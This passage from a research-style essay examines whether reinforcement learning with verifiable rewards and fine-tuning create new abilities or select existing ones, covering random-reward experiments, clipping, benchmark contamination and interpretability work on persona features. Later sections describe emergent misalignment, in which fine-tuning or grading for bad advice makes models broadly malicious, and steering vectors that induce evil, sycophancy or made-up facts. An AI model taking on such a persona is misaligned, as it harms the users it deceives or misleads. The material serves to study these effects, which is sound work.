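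### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

Pass@k can test the selection account. If a base model, given enough attempts, can solve every problem that its trained version solves, training may only have made existing solutions more frequent.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on the first to 60% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt.

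| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets 256 attempts at each.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR on thousands of problems did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the success rate with one attempt on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved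 within 256 attempts fell.

The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by its trained version, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two competition problems. They conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, improved pass@k even at large k. This suggests that demonstrations can add ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

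One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the base model solved seven in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For five of these, at least one of its solutions was sound, and a sixth was ambiguous.

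Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, extended the objection by counting an attempt only if its answer was correct and another AI model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was much smaller on easier tests and absent on Minerva. They also found that RLVR improved pass@k on programming problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely, although Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models.

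Wen's result weakens the general claim that RLVR can only select, but it doesn't show that a single problem can extend what a model can do, because both groups used thousands of training problems.

The pass@k argument also depends on an arbitrary limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Selecting a solution that a model writes once in 1,024 attempts would take about 10 bits, and selecting one that it writes once in a billion would take about 30. Calling the first "already there" and the second "new" requires a cutoff somewhere between them, which is a reason to treat the difference as one of degree.

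*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) offers different evidence for elicitation. It finds that a model's parameters change along a nearly straight path during RLVR, and interprets this as amplifying lines of reasoning that dominate from the earliest stages of training. But a straight path could still lead to behavior that the base model would almost never produce, so this evidence is weaker than directly comparing what the base and trained models can do.

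### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to find where in the model's answers the improvement occurs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to reproduce the gain in the base model without changing its parameters.

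In their main experiment, both models assessed the same partial answer before each new token. If they agreed on the most likely next token, the base model sampled as usual. If they disagreed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. They borrowed only about 4% of the tokens in this way, but accuracy reached 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain:

(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) ≈ 0.905

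This shows that the base model can write most of a better answer, which supports selection. But the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% amounts to about 250 borrowed choices per answer, and each choice affected everything the base model wrote afterward.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler explanations:

| Method | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
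| Same opening, with the base model's top choice where the models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Trained model's choice where the models disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Starting each of the base model's answers with "Alright," the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain from training. A single word adds no mathematical knowledge, so the base model must already have had what it needed for this part of the gain. But the figure may be fragile, because starting with "Alright, I" recovered only about 17%.

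The later choices contributed more, and they were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered its accuracy to 4.48%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Training seems to have improved how the model chooses what to write at particular moments, which a list of useful words can't capture.

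If training only made the base model's most likely answers even more likely, sharpening its probabilities should have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues approximated this sharpening by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would then have probabilities of about 84% and 16%. On AIME, this did no better than choosing the most likely token at each step. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 17.7% of the gain from training.

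This is evidence against the simplest form of selection, in which training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. It is weaker evidence against selection in general, because training can also reinforce good answers that the base model rarely gives. The sharpening method also raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The experiment also complicates the pass@k argument. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combined model 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore useful in a way its own pass@256 score didn't show, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. But the combined model's lead over the base model was not statistically clear, so the result doesn't establish that training created solutions the base model couldn't reach.

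Zhang and colleagues trained on thousands of problems, so their results can't show how training on one example works. Repeating the test on a model trained only on the sail problem would show whether a single example improves these later choices or mainly changes how answers begin and end.

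## Random and incorrect rewards that still raise scores

A researcher can test whether the content of a reward raises scores in reinforcement learning by repeating the training run with rewards assigned by coin flip, whether or not the answers are right. Drug trials use placebos in the same way, because people often recover for reasons unrelated to the drug. If scores still rise with random rewards, the cause must be something else in the run, such as the model's existing habits, the choice of training problems or the algorithm.

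When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score rose almost three-quarters as much as when they rewarded correct answers.

### Five rewards for one model

The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. It then trained with GRPO on competition math problems for 300 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 64 problems at each step. The runs differed only in the rule that gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0.

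| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it has something in the answer box | 13.8 points |

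Majority voting used no answer key at all, and it came within two points of the correct labels.

Only the random reward is independent of the model's response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that an incorrect reward still depends on the answer checker, and a format reward depends on the response. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the right answer, so the reward still favored mostly sound reasoning. The slightly wrong label on the sail problem may have been harmless for the same reason. To match even a wrong label, a model must also finish its answer in a form that the checker can read.

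The model still gained 15 to 20 points when the coin was biased, with the chance of a reward set to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a reward, so a typical step has a single group that provides any signal. When the chance was zero, GRPO had no signal and the score didn't change.

The base model's starting score is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, for comparing trained models with a base model tested under poor conditions. Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this criticism. The base model scored 63.2% with another research group's prompt and 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text before each problem. The second score is only about two points below that of the model trained on coin flips.

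Models trained with three of the prompts, including the official one, ended at similar scores, so a prompt that gives a higher starting score mostly leads to a smaller gain. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore be recovery from a prompt that suited the model badly.

### Newer questions and other models

On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, while random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other four types of reward produced changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Each test has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing.

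Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points from each of the two most informative rewards. No other training signal raised either model's score by more than 0.4 points, and one lowered one model's score by 11.5 points.

The same random rewards thus helped one model and had no effect on another, or harmed it. Since the rewards contained no information in either case, the different results must come from differences between the models before this training.

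### Mathematics written as Python

Shao and colleagues found one such difference in how the models write. Before this training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The researchers call this habit "code reasoning".

In one example, the model had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, then wrote the program's output itself as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

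Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Format and incorrect rewards raised that share to about 90% within 15 steps.

The higher share alone doesn't account for the whole gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the overall score would have become:

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

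That is a gain of about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. Averaged across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Another 21.4% came from problems it answered in words both before and after training, so other habits must have changed too. One of them was repetition. Rewarding any answer that didn't repeat the same string more than ten times also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models.

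The researchers then changed the amount of code directly. They made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," without any training:

| Model | Usual score | Score with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

A single sentence recovered 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is strong evidence that the habit of reasoning in code causes part of the improvement. When answers containing Python earned no reward, the format reward stopped helping this model. The incorrect reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder tests, so code reasoning is only part of the explanation.

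With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose sharply, then fell as its answers in words became more accurate. Correct and random rewards therefore seem to raise scores in partly different ways, so the 7.7-point gap between them is a poor estimate of what the correct answers contributed. Those answers may have replaced some of the gain that random rewards produced, as well as adding to it.

### How clipping could turn coin flips into a push

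It is still strange that random rewards would favor code, since answers with and without code were equally likely to be rewarded. Most answers already contained code, but that doesn't explain it, because most of the answers GRPO discouraged also contained code.

With a random reward, an answer's advantage averages zero, regardless of its content. The average push on a token is this average advantage multiplied by the effect of the update, so it is also zero. Any one step still moves the model, because a group of 16 coin flips rarely splits evenly, but no direction is more likely than another.

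Shao and colleagues argue that clipping breaks this symmetry. Clipping is GRPO's limit on changes in a token's probability, here 20%. The model wrote 1,024 answers per step, and the optimizer used them for eight updates in a row. At the first update, the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one is exactly 1. By the later updates the ratio has drifted, and what happens next depends on where it is:

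- **Between 0.8 and 1.2**, a positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The two cancel on average.
- **Above 1.2**, clipping removes the upward push but leaves the downward one, so the average push is down.
- **Below 0.8**, clipping removes the downward push but leaves the upward one, so the average push is up.

On average, then, clipping moves a token back toward the permitted range. The range is proportional to the token's old probability, so its effect differs between likely and unlikely tokens:

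| Old probability | Lower limit (× 0.8) | Upper limit (× 1.2) | Possible average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.08, which is impossible | up only |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | up or down |

A token's probability can rise from 0.90 to 1 without resistance, but one that starts at 0.02 meets resistance after rising by 0.004. Random increases can therefore persist for likely tokens but tend to be temporary for unlikely ones. Over many updates, the model should concentrate on what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is often Python.

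Most of the clipping probably happens at unlikely tokens, because they reach their limits much sooner. Updates change the scores from which a network computes probabilities, so log-odds are a better measure of the distance to a limit. A token that falls from 0.90 to its floor of 0.72 moves by 1.25 in natural log-odds, but one that rises from 0.02 to its ceiling of 0.024 moves by only 0.19. Falling from 0.02 to the floor of 0.016 is a change of 0.23, so an unlikely token reaches its ceiling a little before its floor.

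In Shao and colleagues' runs, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. They removed clipping in three ways, one by turning it off in the code and two by changing batch sizes so that each set of answers was used for only one update. Random rewards did not reliably raise scores in any of the three cases.

This comparison is imperfect. The runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs with clipping turned off were erratic, though some still reached high scores. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their original June 2025 paper. In their February 2026 revision, they gave clipping as the main explanation and concluded that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

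### Runs that improved without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They trained the same model on the same problems with random rewards and nearly identical settings. The model often improved without clipping, and it got worse in some runs with clipping.

They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They estimate that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and they consider that correction too small to be a useful signal.

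The estimate is weaker evidence than the runs. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages out to zero, so it acts as noise. Noise accumulates with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady push accumulates in proportion to that number. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would match it after about 17² = 289 independent updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs had 2,400. The estimate doesn't measure whether the correction from clipping is that steady.

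Chen and colleagues argue that clipping instead lowers entropy, which makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to the upper clipping limit and finds that the lower limit raises entropy. But Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy rose and when it fell, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains.

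One proposed explanation is that random rewards help a model when it is already strong on the training problems. The argument compares how much reinforcement correct answers should receive with how much they get by chance. If a model solves a problem in c of 16 attempts, the expected loss of reinforcement is c(16 − c)/16. Strong models lose less, since the loss is 4 when 8 attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

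However, with correct rewards the total push toward the right answers would also be c(16 − c)/16, so the expected loss equals that entire push for strong and weak models alike. The formula helps explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why their scores go up.

Chen and colleagues' best evidence for their view comes from a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The effect therefore also occurs outside Qwen models.

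Work by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues supports part of each account. On a toy repeated-choice problem with no language model, GRPO favored the options that were more likely to begin with, and a simpler algorithm did not. When they trained language models on random rewards, simpler algorithms left performance flat, while GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. So GRPO does seem to have a bias, but it doesn't reliably improve reasoning.

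These groups ran slightly different experiments. Oertell and colleagues used a different training set, a learning rate one-fifth as high and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues say that Shao's prompt lacked the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, although Shao's paper describes using Qwen's official prompt, which includes it. Such details could matter a great deal for a model that gains 19 points from Latin filler.

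Some gains without correct labels don't depend on clipping. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) disabled clipping and still found significant gains from a reward based only on an answer's format and length. Unlike a random reward, this one provides useful information, because it favors finished answers of a suitable length.

### Test questions in the pretraining text

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen models had seen the test questions in pretraining. To check, they gave models the first part of each question and had them generate the rest. One question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40%, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

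With the first 60% of each question, the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B were:

| Test | Qwen: rest of question reproduced exactly | Llama: rest of question reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. It could hardly have worked out so many answers from incomplete questions, so it must have memorized much of the test. Memorization also fits the weaker results on AIME 2025, which the model can't have seen in training.

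Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each a chain of 5 or 10 calculations on random numbers. The answers often have many decimal places, so the researchers replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 with a score for how close the model came to the correct answer. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and did not reliably improve its performance. When the researchers reversed the reward, so that worse answers scored higher, its performance quickly collapsed.

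*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized answers. It accepts Shao's derivation of the clipping bias but disagrees about what the bias amplifies. On MATH-500, the memorized answers already have high probabilities, so clipping favors them. In the 10-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5. Random updates rarely move it to the clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping has little effect.

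The arithmetic test is good evidence that random rewards don't improve performance on every kind of problem, but weaker evidence that memorization explains the gains on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in more than how familiar their problems are to the model. Long chains of decimals need accurate calculation at every step. A habit of writing out algebra in Python might help with word problems but do little for this kind of arithmetic, even if the model had memorized nothing.

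### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of retrieval in the model's internal activity. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards, their term for rewards unrelated or opposed to correct reasoning. During training on incorrect rewards, the correct answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to the model, while the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable.

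Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. In one test, they selected questions that the trained model got right and the original model got wrong, then restored parts of those three layers to their original values. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, which the model can't have memorized, the same change made no difference.

But Yan and colleagues treated a question as memorized if the model's answer changed from wrong to right. This would also count questions the model newly solved because it stopped repeating itself or switched to Python. They also report that the original model solves 78% of these MATH-500 questions, which is odd for a set chosen because that model had failed on them.

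A more selective test damped the suspected neurons only when a classifier judged a question likely to trigger retrieval. Of 128 questions that the trained model had newly solved, the classifier flagged 79, and the intervention made the model fail on 19. These failures are evidence that some of the gain depended on the memory mechanism. The intervention had almost no effect on newer tests. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because the damping was too weak or because they had another source.

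Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where memory can't be the reason. The model improved on roughly the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### How far the explanations conflict

The code-reasoning and memorization explanations may both be partly right. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which stored answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories, so its use of code depends on familiar wording. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of the answers they consider memorized. The model may well have learned both the questions and the Python method from the same solutions on the web.

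Shao's group found that gains without clipping were unreliable, whereas Chen's group found that they were common. Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination isn't needed for gains, citing their distilled Llama model. But they say that its base model and its teacher had both seen MATH-500, so this model can't show whether contamination is needed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

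All of these explanations still attribute the gain to what was already in the model. They differ on whether training elicits a method, a memory or a general competence, and on which part of the algorithm elicits it. None of them requires the reward to contain information about mathematics, just as coin-flip labels add nothing to excess description length.

Even when a coin flip decides the reward, the training problems still affect the result. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it was trained on math problems with random rewards. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it improved little on one math test and got worse on another. Training on math problems strengthens a model's mathematical habits, even when the rewards don't depend on its answers.

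The control also can't show that correct rewards only elicit what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* reports that surprising results like these depend on whether the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. On tasks where Qwen had little skill and hadn't memorized answers, such as the 10-step arithmetic, only correct rewards reliably made a difference.

### Good habits and bad ones

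The best-supported reading is that, with GRPO's usual clipping, uninformative rewards strengthen whatever a model is already likely to do, which helps only if that behavior is good. Before the experiment, OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, included code in 98.0% of its MATH-500 answers, but only 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. Format rewards and incorrect rewards both lowered its score.

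The result reversed when Shao and colleagues also required answers to contain no Python. The format reward then raised the model's score by 8.9 points, and the incorrect reward raised it by 5.5. The model could already work better without Python than in its usual way, but it needed a reward that distinguished the two.

In the version of their paper published at ICML 2026, Shao and colleagues recommend spurious rewards as a routine control. The same control could be useful for dispositions. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 human verdicts about honesty, and it becomes more honest. The developer could train a second copy on the same answers with the verdicts shuffled. If that copy improved just as much, the correct verdicts contributed little, and the training mostly strengthened the model's existing tendency toward honesty. In a model that tended toward flattery, the same shuffled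 verdicts could strengthen the flattery instead.

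## Whether the disposition was represented before training

Sampling a base model repeatedly and measuring pass@k can show whether it could already solve a math problem, but sampling reveals much less about a disposition. A base model will write an honest witness or a liar depending on the story so far, which shows only that it can write both. Researchers have therefore looked for dispositions in models' internal activity and tested how changing the pretraining text affects the finished assistant's behavior.

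### Directions, features and steering

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the list typically has about 4,000 entries. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how far the activation points in that direction. For example, if the lists had only two entries, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the score is high for sarcastic text and low for other text, researchers say the direction represents sarcasm.

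Researchers can find directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

A high score could be a by-product of the behavior instead of its cause. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding twice the direction above changes (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score from 2.6 to 4.6. If the model then becomes sarcastic, the direction can cause sarcasm. Subtracting the direction tests whether existing sarcasm depends on it. Steering too strongly produces nonsense, so researchers often limit the strength to keep incoherent answers to no more than 10%.

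A direction can show that a disposition was represented before training only if it comes from the model from before that training, or at least works in that model without bringing in information from the later one.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment, which was first seen in models fine-tuned on insecure code. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then gave 44 test prompts to the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activation rose. They steered the model with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

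The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Its activation rose more in every misaligned model examined than in any of the aligned ones.

This feature was therefore in GPT-4o before it was fine-tuned on bad advice, although the researchers had to study the fine-tuned models to find out which feature mattered. Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits (log₂ 2,100,000 ≈ 21), and setting the steering strength takes a few more. The rest of what GPT-4o needed to play a villain was already in the network, which is strong evidence for selection.

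Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned, and the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A score carries little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have used a representation the model already had.

But more than one persona contributed to the fine-tuned models' behavior. Several of the ten features represent sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Different datasets activated different mixtures of these features.

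*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models. It compared models fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice with copies fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. About a fifth of the roughly 30 features selected in each model could induce misalignment in models without the harmful training. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while harmful fine-tuning had produced at most 35%.

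They also steered three of the models with random features that had changed about as much during fine-tuning. At their best settings, these averaged no more than 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features. Steering with an arbitrary feature therefore does not make a model malicious.

However, the features that changed most during fine-tuning were not the ones that steered the model most strongly. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best induced misalignment also did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models. So a feature that can cause a behavior may not be the one through which training caused it.

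### Persona vectors traced through pretraining

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To find the vector for a trait such as evil, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

persona vector = average activation in evil responses − average activation in harmless responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this process can be automated from a plain-language description of the trait. According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, adding the vector for evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts caused the matching behavior, and both prompts and fine-tuning could shift a model along each vector.

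Chen's group extracted the vectors from post-trained models, so the original experiments couldn't show directly when the vectors formed. The evil vector did provide indirect evidence, because it could be broken down into features, such as those for psychological manipulation and insults, that also respond to pretraining text on those subjects.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) looked for persona vectors in 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm," and had the model continue the text. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end.

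Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained model. This is the most direct evidence about timing, because the vectors came from the base model, before any post-training.

The early vectors were only rough versions of the final ones. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.3 is far above chance, but the early and final vectors were still about 73 degrees apart.

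The effects were also modest. In one set of tests, steering raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 on a scale of 100. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors taken from before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

### The Assistant Axis

Villains and flatterers are common in books and on the web, but a helpful AI assistant is a less familiar character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares this character with others in three open-weight chat models. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, and the paper calculates an average activation for each role. The roles differed most along a direction from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The models' default behavior lay near the professional end. The paper defines the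 Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles.

Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained models, then used it to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to." Steering toward the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who described a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

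For Gemma, the researchers also ran the base model on the role-playing answers written by its post-trained version. The main direction along which the roles differed was nearly the same in both models (cosine similarity 0.93). Because both models processed the same text, this shows that the base model can distinguish the characters, but not that it would write them.

In the base models, the axis represented helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training added other associations, including being an AI. Post-training therefore seems to have selected a manner the model already represented and attached it to a new identity.

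The axis also measures something narrower than good character. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often after playing a demon.

### Features that appear after fine-tuning

These methods are better at finding old representations than new ones. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation only from the directions in its dictionary. If the dictionary was learned from pretraining data, a new direction may show up as reconstruction error or as a mixture of old features. Marks and colleagues add that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the published evidence toward selection.

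A crosscoder addresses part of this problem by learning one dictionary of features for two models, with a separate version of each feature for each model. A feature that is strong in the fine-tuned model and weak in the original may be new. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found that standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. These changes are small and rare, so missing them barely reduces the crosscoder's overall accuracy.

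The new version of the crosscoder is also trained to reconstruct the difference between the two models. It found features that controlled the trained behavior in all ten test cases, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. The new version found no such differences between two identical models.

Steering can wrongly suggest that a disposition was represented before training. In one test case, researchers had fine-tuned a model on documents stating that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but it agreed when Kassem and colleagues added a steering direction learned by comparing it with the fine-tuned model. The original model presumably had concepts of baking and temperature, but it did not have this belief.

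The direction itself may have supplied some of the missing information. A direction made of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, far more than the 21 bits needed to pick a feature from GPT-4o's dictionary. Steering an earlier model with a direction learned from a later one is therefore weak evidence that the earlier model already had the behavior. This also applies to the base-model tests of the Assistant Axis, because the axis came from post-trained models.

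The method had less effect on a preference for cats that a model had acquired from training on number sequences. Adding the learned direction to the original model made it talk more about animals in general but did not produce a clear preference for cats.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning can create new features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning in the first few checkpoints of RLVR but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviors that RLVR built from scratch. But the features may have been present before training without being active.

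Other comparisons suggest that supervised fine-tuning adds more to a model than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a base model with two trained versions of it, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the trained model, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer.

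Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They steered each base model with directions for particular reasoning behaviors and used a classifier to decide when to apply them. This recovered about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained on another model's solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while training on solutions installs new ones. The 11% is weaker evidence than the 76%, since the method could also have missed mechanisms the base model already had.

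These two comparisons mostly concern reasoning. Many persona experiments use supervised fine-tuning, so evidence that reinforcement learning reuses features the model already had doesn't show that the training in those experiments does too.

### Representing a trait without having it

Even a direction found in a base model shows only that the model represents the trait, not that it tends to act on it. A model needs some representation of cruelty to predict a villain's next line, and an assistant needs one to recognize and refuse a cruel request. If finding a direction were the test for a disposition, nearly every familiar trait would count as present before post-training, including many that the finished assistant rarely shows.

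The two can also change separately. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of the fine-tuning data was malicious code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. In OLMo-3, steering toward evil or sycophancy became less effective after preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers, but the directions from early pretraining still worked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe post-training as adjusting a persona's volume.

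Vetter and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on text that activates the features behind misalignment is enough to create the disposition. From a million web documents, they retrieved those that activated these features most strongly, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

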